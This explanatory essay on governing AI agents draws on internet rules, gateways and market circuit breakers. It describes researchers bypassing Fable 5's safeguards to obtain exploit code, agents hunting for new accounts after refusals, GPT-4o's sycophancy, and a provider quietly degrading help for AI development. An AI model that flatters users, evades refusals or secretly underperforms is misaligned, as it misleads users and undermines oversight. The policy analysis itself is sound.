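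AI companies have strained that goodwill. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. It later reported that AI bots' share of visits to those sites rose from one in 200 at the start of 2025 to one in 31 at the end. TollBit profits from concern about such bots, but an independent study also found bots disobeying robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on a university's websites and watched 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

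Companies also disagree about what the rule covers. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of fetching forbidden pages with software disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. In December 2025, OpenAI changed its documentation to warn that robots.txt may not apply to pages ChatGPT fetches at a user's request. On this view, the rule doesn't cover much of what AI agents do.

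A sender that ignores network congestion may lose its own packets, but a crawler that ignores robots.txt loses nothing immediately and gets data that compliant competitors do not have.

### Rules that spread slowly

Participants may also accept a rule but take decades to adopt it. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the original system allows only about 4.3 billion. The IETF published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995, and the central supply of old addresses ran out in 2011. Fewer than 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in mid-2012, and about half did by 2026.

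IPv6 does not work directly with the older system, so a network that switched early still had to keep the old one running to reach everyone else. It paid most of the cost up front, while most of the benefit depended on others switching too. Network owners also found a workaround that let many devices share one old address. By contrast, a computer updated with Jacobson and Karels's rule could still talk to any other and often got better service straight away.

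A rule for AI agents could spread quickly if a few large providers included it in their software. Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observes, so an update from each would cover most of that traffic. The rule would take longer to reach agents that people run on their own machines, and those people could remove it.

### Clients that try again

Automated clients usually retry failed requests. This is sensible for one client, but thousands doing it at once can cause a retry storm, which is congestion collapse in a service instead of a network.

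Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Clients abandon a request after five seconds without an answer and send it again, but the service still processes the abandoned requests in order. If the service stops for ten seconds, 800 clients are waiting when it restarts, and their repeats have brought the queue to 1,200 requests. Clients have already abandoned the requests at the front. Repeats now add 160 requests per second to the 80 new ones, so the queue keeps growing and every answer comes too late, even though the original fault is gone and the service is working at full capacity.

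If the clients had waited 15 seconds before retrying, none would have sent a repeat request. The queue would have reached 800 and cleared within 40 seconds of the restart. Because a client can't know in advance how long to wait, engineers make it double the wait after each failure. They also add a random delay so that clients don't all return at the same moment. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers also describe a retry budget, under which a client stops retrying once retries reach 10% of its traffic.

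A collapse of this kind prolonged the outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began when two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the network addresses of a database service that many other services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. By then, an internal system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them, and it tried to renew them all. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back in the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

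AWS engineers had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every registration. The collapse lasted up to three hours after the database was working again, and delays in other systems continued into the afternoon. AWS planned to limit incoming work in a related system based on queue length. The case shows that retries can paralyse a system even when one company owns every part of it and nobody is competing for a larger share.

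### What a slow-down rule for AI agents would need

AI agents could make retry storms worse because they pass work to one another. If one agent calls a second, the second calls a tool, and the tool queries a database, with up to three attempts at each step, one task can send the database 27 requests. A language model may also try again after the software underneath it has stopped retrying. Unlike a simple client, it might respond to a refusal by looking for another account or another route to the same service.

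The rule that makes agents slow down should be in the software that sends their requests, where the model cannot override it. The web already has a standard reply for "too many requests", which can include how long to wait. The sending software could enforce that wait, double it after repeated failures and set one limit on retries for the whole task, including any work the agent delegates.

Owners would still have a reason to remove the rule, so the service should make removal pointless. It could keep a separate queue for each owner and serve the queues in turn, so that sending faster only lengthens the owner's own queue. Giving each agent its own queue instead would repeat the problem of browsers with many connections. If nine owners ran one agent each and a tenth owner ran 91, the tenth owner would get 91% of the capacity even if all its agents obeyed the rule. Keeping queues by owner requires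 a way to tell which agents have the same owner, such as a name registry.

Even a rule that everyone followed would deal only with overload, which quickly causes delays or refusals that the senders' software can detect. But when agents fill a shared database with redundant notes, each writer sees only slightly slower searches and cannot tell whose notes caused the slowdown. The database operator would have to create a signal, for example by refusing new notes when searches become too slow.

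## Control at the points everyone must pass

The owner of an AI agent can remove a slow-down rule from its software, but the agent may still need a domain name, a payment card or someone else's AI model. Each of these can be a gateway, a point that participants must pass to act. Whoever runs a gateway can refuse entry, set conditions for entry, or change the version of a system that everyone uses. The internet has relied on gateways for decades, and the organisations that run them rarely use their full power.

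### Who decides what on the internet

To open example.com, a computer needs the numerical address of the machine that hosts the site. It first looks up which machines hold the records for names ending in .com, then uses those records to find the address. Endings such as .com are called top-level domains, and the master list of them is the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, maintains that list. The records for all names under each ending are kept by a registry, such as the one the company Verisign runs for .com.

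| Body | What it can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Which general endings exist, and which companies may run them or sell names under them | What a website publishes, or which machines may connect to the internet |
| A registry | Whether a name under its own ending leads anywhere | Whether the site's owner registers another name elsewhere |
| The IETF | What its technical standards require | Whether anyone follows them |

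American courts often order Verisign to redirect .com names that criminals use. The server behind a redirected name stays connected, so its owner can register another name. In 2013, the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay moved through at least six country-code domains this way.

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, whose staff authorised every change before Verisign published it. Supporters of ending the contract argued that American control gave other governments a reason to build separate naming systems. Opponents feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence, and four US states sued to keep the contract. A judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. New bylaws gave representatives of ICANN's participants, including registries, governments and internet users, the power to reject its budget and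 remove its directors. American courts still have authority over ICANN because it is a Californian organisation.

### Why ICANN did not disconnect Russia

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN for strict sanctions. According to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, he asked it to suspend the top-level domains run from Russia, such as .ru, cancel the security certificates of sites under them, and shut down the root servers in Russia, which hold copies of the root zone.

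ICANN refused within days. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Neylon, 2022) quotes the organisation's explanation that its role in country domains is mainly to check requests from authorised parties in each country. Global policies did not allow it to disconnect a country on its own initiative. On a mailing list for network operators, the engineer David Conrad (2022) noted that only a court or executive order could change this, and that even such an order might not. In 2014 an American court had refused to let people with legal claims against Iran seize the country's domain, .ir. An appeals court upheld the result in 2016 because a seizure would have harmed many others who relied on the domain.

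Removing .ru would have cut off independent Russian news sites along with government ones. It might also have had little effect inside Russia, where a 2019 law had provided for a national copy of the naming system. ARTICLE 19 considered ICANN's refusal consistent with human rights law.

Other companies took narrower action. Murphy (2022), in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*, reports that the domain name sellers Namecheap, IONOS, GoDaddy and 101domain restricted business with Russian customers. He also reports that 36 technology policy veterans proposed a list of sanctioned domain names and addresses that could be blocked without removing the whole .ru domain.

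### When browsers stop trusting a certificate authority

A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a domain name. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers such as Google and Mozilla decide which authorities to trust. If a browser maker removes an authority from its list, the browser's users see a security warning on every site that uses that authority's certificates.

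In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves at least 531 false certificates. They used one to impersonate Google to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in but didn't warn the browser makers. When they found out weeks later, they removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it went bankrupt the same month. Many Dutch public services used DigiNotar's certificates, so the government asked Microsoft to delay the update that removed it in the Netherlands while the services found replacements.

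Symantec was much larger and had at one time issued about 30% of the web's valid certificates. In March 2017, Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. Google withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in stages and finished only in October 2018. That month, Mozilla postponed its own last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still hadn't switched certificates.

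Suppose replacing a certificate immediately costs a website $500. Removing a certificate authority with 1,000 customers then costs those customers $500,000 in total, while removing one with a million customers costs $500 million. A browser maker that weighs this harm will tolerate much worse conduct from the larger authority. A year's notice might reduce the cost to $20 per site, or $20 million for the larger authority's customers, but browsers would have to keep trusting that authority for the year.

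Gateway power can be strong yet seldom used. Exclusion takes effect without the excluded party's cooperation, but it also harms everyone who depends on that party, and the harm grows as the gateway becomes more important. Browser makers have found a way to partly reduce this harm. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would keep accepting certificates already issued by the certificate authority Entrust but reject new ones, so that websites could switch when their certificates expired.

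Exclusion can also lead people to build another gateway. After foreign certificate authorities stopped serving some Russian organisations in 2022, Russia set up a state certificate authority, and the Russian company Yandex made its browser accept that authority's certificates.

### Identities that are costly to replace

Banning an AI agent achieves little unless agents have verified identities, which Tomašev and colleagues propose. Their scheme would also cover any agents that an agent creates. If an agent broke the rules, the market could cancel its credentials, freeze its assets and examine its past transactions.

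They also suggest that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks. Suppose an agent gains $30 by cheating on a task, and overseers catch half of all cheats. If a new identity is free, a banned agent loses nothing. If a caught agent also loses a deposit, cheating becomes unprofitable on average once the deposit is above $60. Honest owners get their money back, but a small business with many agents might struggle to set aside enough for all the deposits.

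In this proposal, an independent AI overseer would decide whether an agent had been malicious or negligent. An owner could lose a deposit because the overseer made a mistake, and a dishonest agent might try to manipulate the overseer. Registration alone also guarantees little, since many entries in the public blockchain registry are empty. Somebody has to check who the owners are, and there is no equivalent of ICANN to decide who may run registries for AI agents.

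### Signing requests to websites

A website often cannot tell which company's agent is visiting, because any program can claim to be any other. With Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator creates two linked keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes a link to the published one, which the website fetches and uses to check the signature. The signature expires quickly, often within about a minute, so a copied one soon becomes useless.

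The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) sets out the pointer, the format of the published keys and where a website can find them. It is still a draft, which an IETF working group adopted on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group had planned to submit a standard for approval by the end of April, according to an online guide, *web-bot-auth*.

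Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft has no formal standing, according to the notice on an earlier proposal by Meunier and Major, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*. Another draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish who they are, what their agents are for and how many requests to expect.

Some companies have started signing and checking agent requests without waiting for a standard. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025, and Cloudflare checks signatures for the websites it protects. Nobody seems to have measured what share of agent requests have a valid signature.

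A signature identifies whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show whether the agent is honest or which user it works for. Websites also can't yet refuse all unsigned requests, since that would turn away ordinary people using browsers, so an agent that poses as a person can still get in. For now, signing mostly helps well-behaved agents prove who they are, so that a website can admit them without also admitting agents that impersonate them.

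Websites could accept a few well-known bot operators and reject the rest, which would favour large companies. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to admit bots and limit their request rates without linking a request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy, but it would make it harder for a website that was harmed to find out who was responsible.

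### Payment networks

An agent that buys things needs a way to pay. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for identifying approved shopping agents. Mastercard's system gives an agent a substitute card number, called a token, that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder sets. A bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card, so this control is more precise than removing a country's domain from the DNS root zone.

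Payment companies have also shown how much damage a gateway can do without a court's involvement. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic messages but had not been convicted of a crime. WikiLeaks later reported losing 95% of its revenue, and it began accepting bitcoin donations, which the card networks could not block.

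Agents can already pay in digital currencies. A payment network also has no power over agents that do harm without buying anything, such as those that fill a shared database with useless notes.

### One model behind many agents

Most owners of AI agents don't run the model themselves. Their agents send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model and returns its answers. The provider can refuse a customer or block a type of request. It can also replace the model or change the system prompt, which is the set of instructions it adds to every conversation. Either change can alter the behaviour of millions of agents within hours, whereas the internet's switch to IPv6 has taken decades.

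A single update to a model could correct a dangerous habit in all the agents that run on it, or introduce one. Businesses can often choose a fixed version of a model, which delays an update until they switch or the provider retires that version. This protects them from sudden changes but also slows urgent fixes.

Agents that share a model are more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent that checks invoices misses one fraud in 100. If a second agent makes its mistakes independently and also misses one in 100, only one fraud in 10,000 gets past both. If both agents run on the same model and overlook the same frauds, one in 100 still gets through.

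Using different models helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault in a shared model can spread quickly, as an OpenAI update to GPT-4o showed. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

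OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours, less time than it had taken to notice the fault.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up can indicate that an answer helped, but people may also give one to an answer that flatters them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

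Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the fault but might not have revealed it, because the trial users had rated the update well.

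ChatGPT was mostly giving advice, so people could still decide whether to follow it. An equally sycophantic agent could act on a bad idea instead of just praising it. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and treating problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had two models withdrawn worldwide by acting through their provider, Anthropic, which controlled access to them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos.

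At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about computer chips for China, but none had been this broad before.

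An order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to cut off every user at the gateway, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Its less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. This account is Anthropic's own, and the government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders could not properly weigh the two sides.

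On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that they included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocked a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

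### What the withdrawal did to users

The best evidence on users comes from software developers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 people who had used Fable during its first three days with 8,908 who had stayed with Opus 4.8. It counted their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and how many the projects merged, or accepted, within a week.

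While Fable was available, 82.3% of its users' pull requests named it. During the withdrawal, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable returned, only 26.9% named it. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable, but the 95% confidence interval was -1.4 to 4.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The developers didn't slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards.

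Losing Fable did not noticeably disrupt the developers' work, at least by these measures. But they had used it for only three days and could switch to a slightly weaker model in the same program. The merge rate was a poor way to detect a loss of quality, because it was already about 93% before Fable's release, and developers had themselves merged 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests. A company that had relied on a model for a year and had no substitute might fare much worse.

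Several things could explain the low use after the return. Some developers may have found Opus good enough, and the stricter filter may have put others off. Anthropic also limited how much of a subscription people could spend on Fable, and planned to charge extra for it after 7 July.

Losses in other fields are harder to measure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. According to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, about 100 security experts signed an open letter arguing that attackers could turn to other models while defenders lost a tool they needed. This is plausible, but the letter does not measure the harm.

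### Agents outside the gateway

A provider can withdraw a model only if it controls the computers the model runs on. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody can recall those copies or force their owners to install an update.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries that fear losing access use open-weight models, negotiate guarantees and share computing centres with neighbouring countries. They give figures for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. A country or an attacker that switched to Kimi K3 in July 2026 would therefore have lost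 some capability.

If a provider withdraws access to its model, users can switch to an open-weight one, which protects them when the withdrawal is unfair but also makes a justified withdrawal less effective. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so the cloud companies that rent it out could act as another point of control. This would not cover people who own the hardware, or smaller models that can run on an ordinary computer.

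### Abuse by whoever holds the gateway

Control over a gateway can also be abused. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected the government of using the order to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. A senior official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

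ICANN's policies prevented it from acting like this against Russia, whereas the Commerce Department needed only to send one letter to one company. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process takes time, and a dangerous model might stay in use until it is finished. A law could allow a short emergency suspension that lapses unless the government publishes its reasons and an independent body agrees.

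The threat of exclusion can matter even when nobody carries it out. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and that investors might worry about a government that could turn off its products. After the withdrawal, the company promised to give officials earlier access to new models and dedicate staff to the government's priorities. The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, according to DW.

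Providers can misuse their position too. Willison (2026) describes a policy in Fable's original documentation under which people using the model to develop advanced AI would get less effective help without being told. After AI researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

Users can see that a model has disappeared, but they may blame a slightly worse answer on the difficulty of the task. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. Outsiders could look for hidden restrictions by regularly sending the same tasks from different accounts and comparing the results. However, a provider that recognised the test accounts could treat them better.

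## Emergency stops

The withdrawal of Fable 5 began with a government letter and lasted 19 days. A circuit breaker is an automatic pause that needs no such letter and usually ends within minutes. The United States introduced one for its whole stock market in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day the previous October. More than 30 countries now have similar mechanisms, with mixed results.

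### What a pause can do

Suppose a share loses half its value in a minute because somebody typed an extra zero into a sell order. During a pause in trading, traders can find out that nothing has happened to the company. Slower investors, such as a pension fund whose managers have to confer before buying, also have time to return to the market.

A pause can also break a chain reaction. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price drops to a certain level. One such sale may lower the price enough to trigger the next. Prices can then collapse even though nobody has learned anything new. If trading stops for a moment, buyers can place their orders before the next sale goes through.

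If the company really is bankrupt, a pause only delays the fall, and investors who need cash can't get it in the meantime.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

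Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down by 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's software sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

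The software used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. That afternoon the measure was badly wrong, because high-frequency trading firms' computers were buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds the firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the fund's software sell faster. Buy orders fell to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds.

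At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of price falls. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise soon after trading resumed. The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and its software sold the rest over the next few minutes while prices climbed. The recovery therefore did not depend on the fund stopping its sales.

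CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that futures and shares fell together until the pause, after which only shares kept falling. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway.

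Pauses also contributed to a second crisis that afternoon, in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but firms that normally stood ready to buy all stopped at about the same time. Some traded by hand instead but could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. Where no real offers were left, orders were matched with placeholder quotes, and some shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

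The exchange's pause applied to everyone in that market and ended at a known time, whereas the firms paused and resumed at different times, and no rule required any of them to return. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Regulators responded by adding five-minute pauses for individual shares.

### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016, after a year of violent price swings, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both levels. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) notes that the index reached the second level seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January the index reached both levels again,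 and the market closed for the day 30 minutes after it opened, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The two levels were only about two points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of that size would lock everyone in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do it at once. The American levels are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020, the first level stopped trading on four days, and the market never reached the second. An earlier American version had behaved more like China's. In October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after a fall of about 4.5%, and prices dropped to the next level within 24 minutes of reopening.

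Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts on the two January days failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. But the breaker was not the only cause of the fall. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and Chinese shares fell further that month after the regulator suspended the breaker.

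### The magnet effect

Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the level that triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that investors who have to trade will do so earlier if they fear a halt, even if fewer people are then willing to take the other side. These early trades therefore move prices more.

Suppose trading stops when an index is down 5%, and it is now down 3.5%. Ten investors need cash today, so they want to sell before any halt. The most nervous one sells at 3.5%, the next at 3.6%, and so on up to 4.4%. If each sale pushes the index down another 0.15 percentage points, each one triggers the next, and the tenth triggers the halt. If there are more buyers and each sale moves the index by only 0.05 points, the index stops falling at 3.55% and nobody else sells. Without the halt rule, the ten could have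 spread their sales over the afternoon.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang showed that the effect does not require panic or poor information. In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy more shares. They cannot sell once the market closes, so they have to pay off their loans beforehand. The price at closure therefore reflects only what pessimists think the shares are worth. Optimists foresee this and start selling as the halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely.

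The price falls more at closure when pessimists own less of the wealth. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. The normal price is roughly the average of these two values, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price is about $99 and falls by $9 at closure. If the two groups are equally rich, it is about $95 and falls by $5.

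In the model, a circuit breaker makes the largest daily price swings rarer but moderate ones more common. An exchange that set its trigger using records of trading without a breaker would underestimate how often trading would halt, which is an example of the Lucas critique.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), now including Hao Xing, published a fuller version of the paper with data that support the model's predictions. The draft, which assumed a market with no other flaws, had found only harm to investors. According to the later abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker harms investors when they trade mainly to share risk but can help them when they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

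*The impacts of circuit breakers on China's stock market* (Li, Hou and Zhang, 2021) found a significant magnet effect in detailed trading data from Shanghai, both for the index and for individual shares.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

By 2015, every American share had a price band that moved with its recent average price. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for five minutes. On 24 August that year, after a fall in Chinese shares, this rule halted trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of those halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares.

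The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms buy the fund when it is cheaper than its shares and sell the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. But the New York Stock Exchange opened trading partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the official start, it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500, according to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Late openings do not fully explain the funds' volatility, since a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile even though Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

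The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Market participants told the SEC that five minutes had been too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds halted again almost immediately. The bands were also twice as wide at the start of the day. If the band narrowed from 10% to 5%, a $50 fund could fall to $45 in one step but would need three steps to recover. The same participants thought the rule had prevented many clearly mistaken trades, so removing it might have been worse.

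Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker did not trigger. The largest fund that follows the S&P 500 fell by 7.8%, more than the 7% needed for a halt, but the published index fell by only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. If half of an index has opened 8% lower and the other half is still counted at its old prices, the index shows a fall of 4%. The breaker was therefore least likely to trigger when trading was most disrupted. Nobody knows whether a 15-minute halt would have helped that morning.

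### What central banks fear from AI agents

These episodes involved software with fairly simple instructions. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered what might happen if AI agents replaced that software. If many agents responded to the same event in the same way, they could make a fall in prices worse. She asked whether markets would need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

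Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a particular rule. She noted that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

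Breeden also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve every action an agent takes. Writing for Reuters, Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

A trading halt would not stop a run on a bank. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and were set to withdraw about $100 billion more the next, as Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve told Congress. Agents that watched for bad news and moved their owners' savings could make such a run faster. A rule that paused withdrawals would also have a magnet effect, because customers would hurry to get their money out before the pause.

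### Whether anyone could use a kill switch

A kill switch would turn AI trading off until somebody turned it back on. Brunnermeier argues that such a switch is partly an illusion. He accepts that short halts have helped contain flash crashes, but thinks AI traders could exploit these halts, for example by triggering one to shut out rivals. Turning the agents off altogether could do more damage than leaving them on.

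Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of shares from a panicking investor and is selling futures to protect its owner against a further fall. If an emergency switch stops the agent when it has covered only $4 million, the other $6 million is exposed, and a 5% fall costs the owner $300,000. The owner's lenders may then demand cash, forcing the owner to sell something else. Many firms would be in this position at once, and the automated traders that usually buy from them would be stopped too.

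Brunnermeier compares this to turning off electronic payments in a country that has stopped using cash. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and people could pay only with cash, which worked because enough of it was still in circulation. If people stop trading by hand, they will also lose the skill to take over from AI agents.

The flash crash supports part of this argument, since it overwhelmed people trading by hand within minutes. But the fallback can be another AI model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, software developers switched to Opus 4.8 with no measurable loss of output. Brunnermeier himself wants firms to be able to switch to rival or older models, and central banks to test what would happen if a widely used model suddenly disappeared. A switch that turns off one faulty model is therefore much more credible than one that turns off every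 model, as long as the replacement does not have the same fault.

### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to divide the market in two. One venue would handle fast trading dominated by AI, and the other would handle slow, simple orders. If the fast venue failed, people could keep trading in the slow one, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move there. Both venues would have fewer buyers and sellers in normal times, a drawback he accepts in order to contain a crisis.

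The slow venue would have to be large enough to absorb a sudden influx of trades. If it normally handled 5% of all trading and the other 95% moved there at once, its volume would rise twentyfold, twice the increase that overwhelmed manual traders in 2010. Much of the fast trading would not need to move, though. When high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds during the flash crash, they were mostly buying and selling the same contracts among themselves.

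Keeping AI out would also be hard, because a person can type in whatever order an AI recommends. A venue could more easily enforce slowness, for example by matching orders only once an hour. Investors would still need a reason to use the slow venue when the fast one offered better prices and immediate trades.

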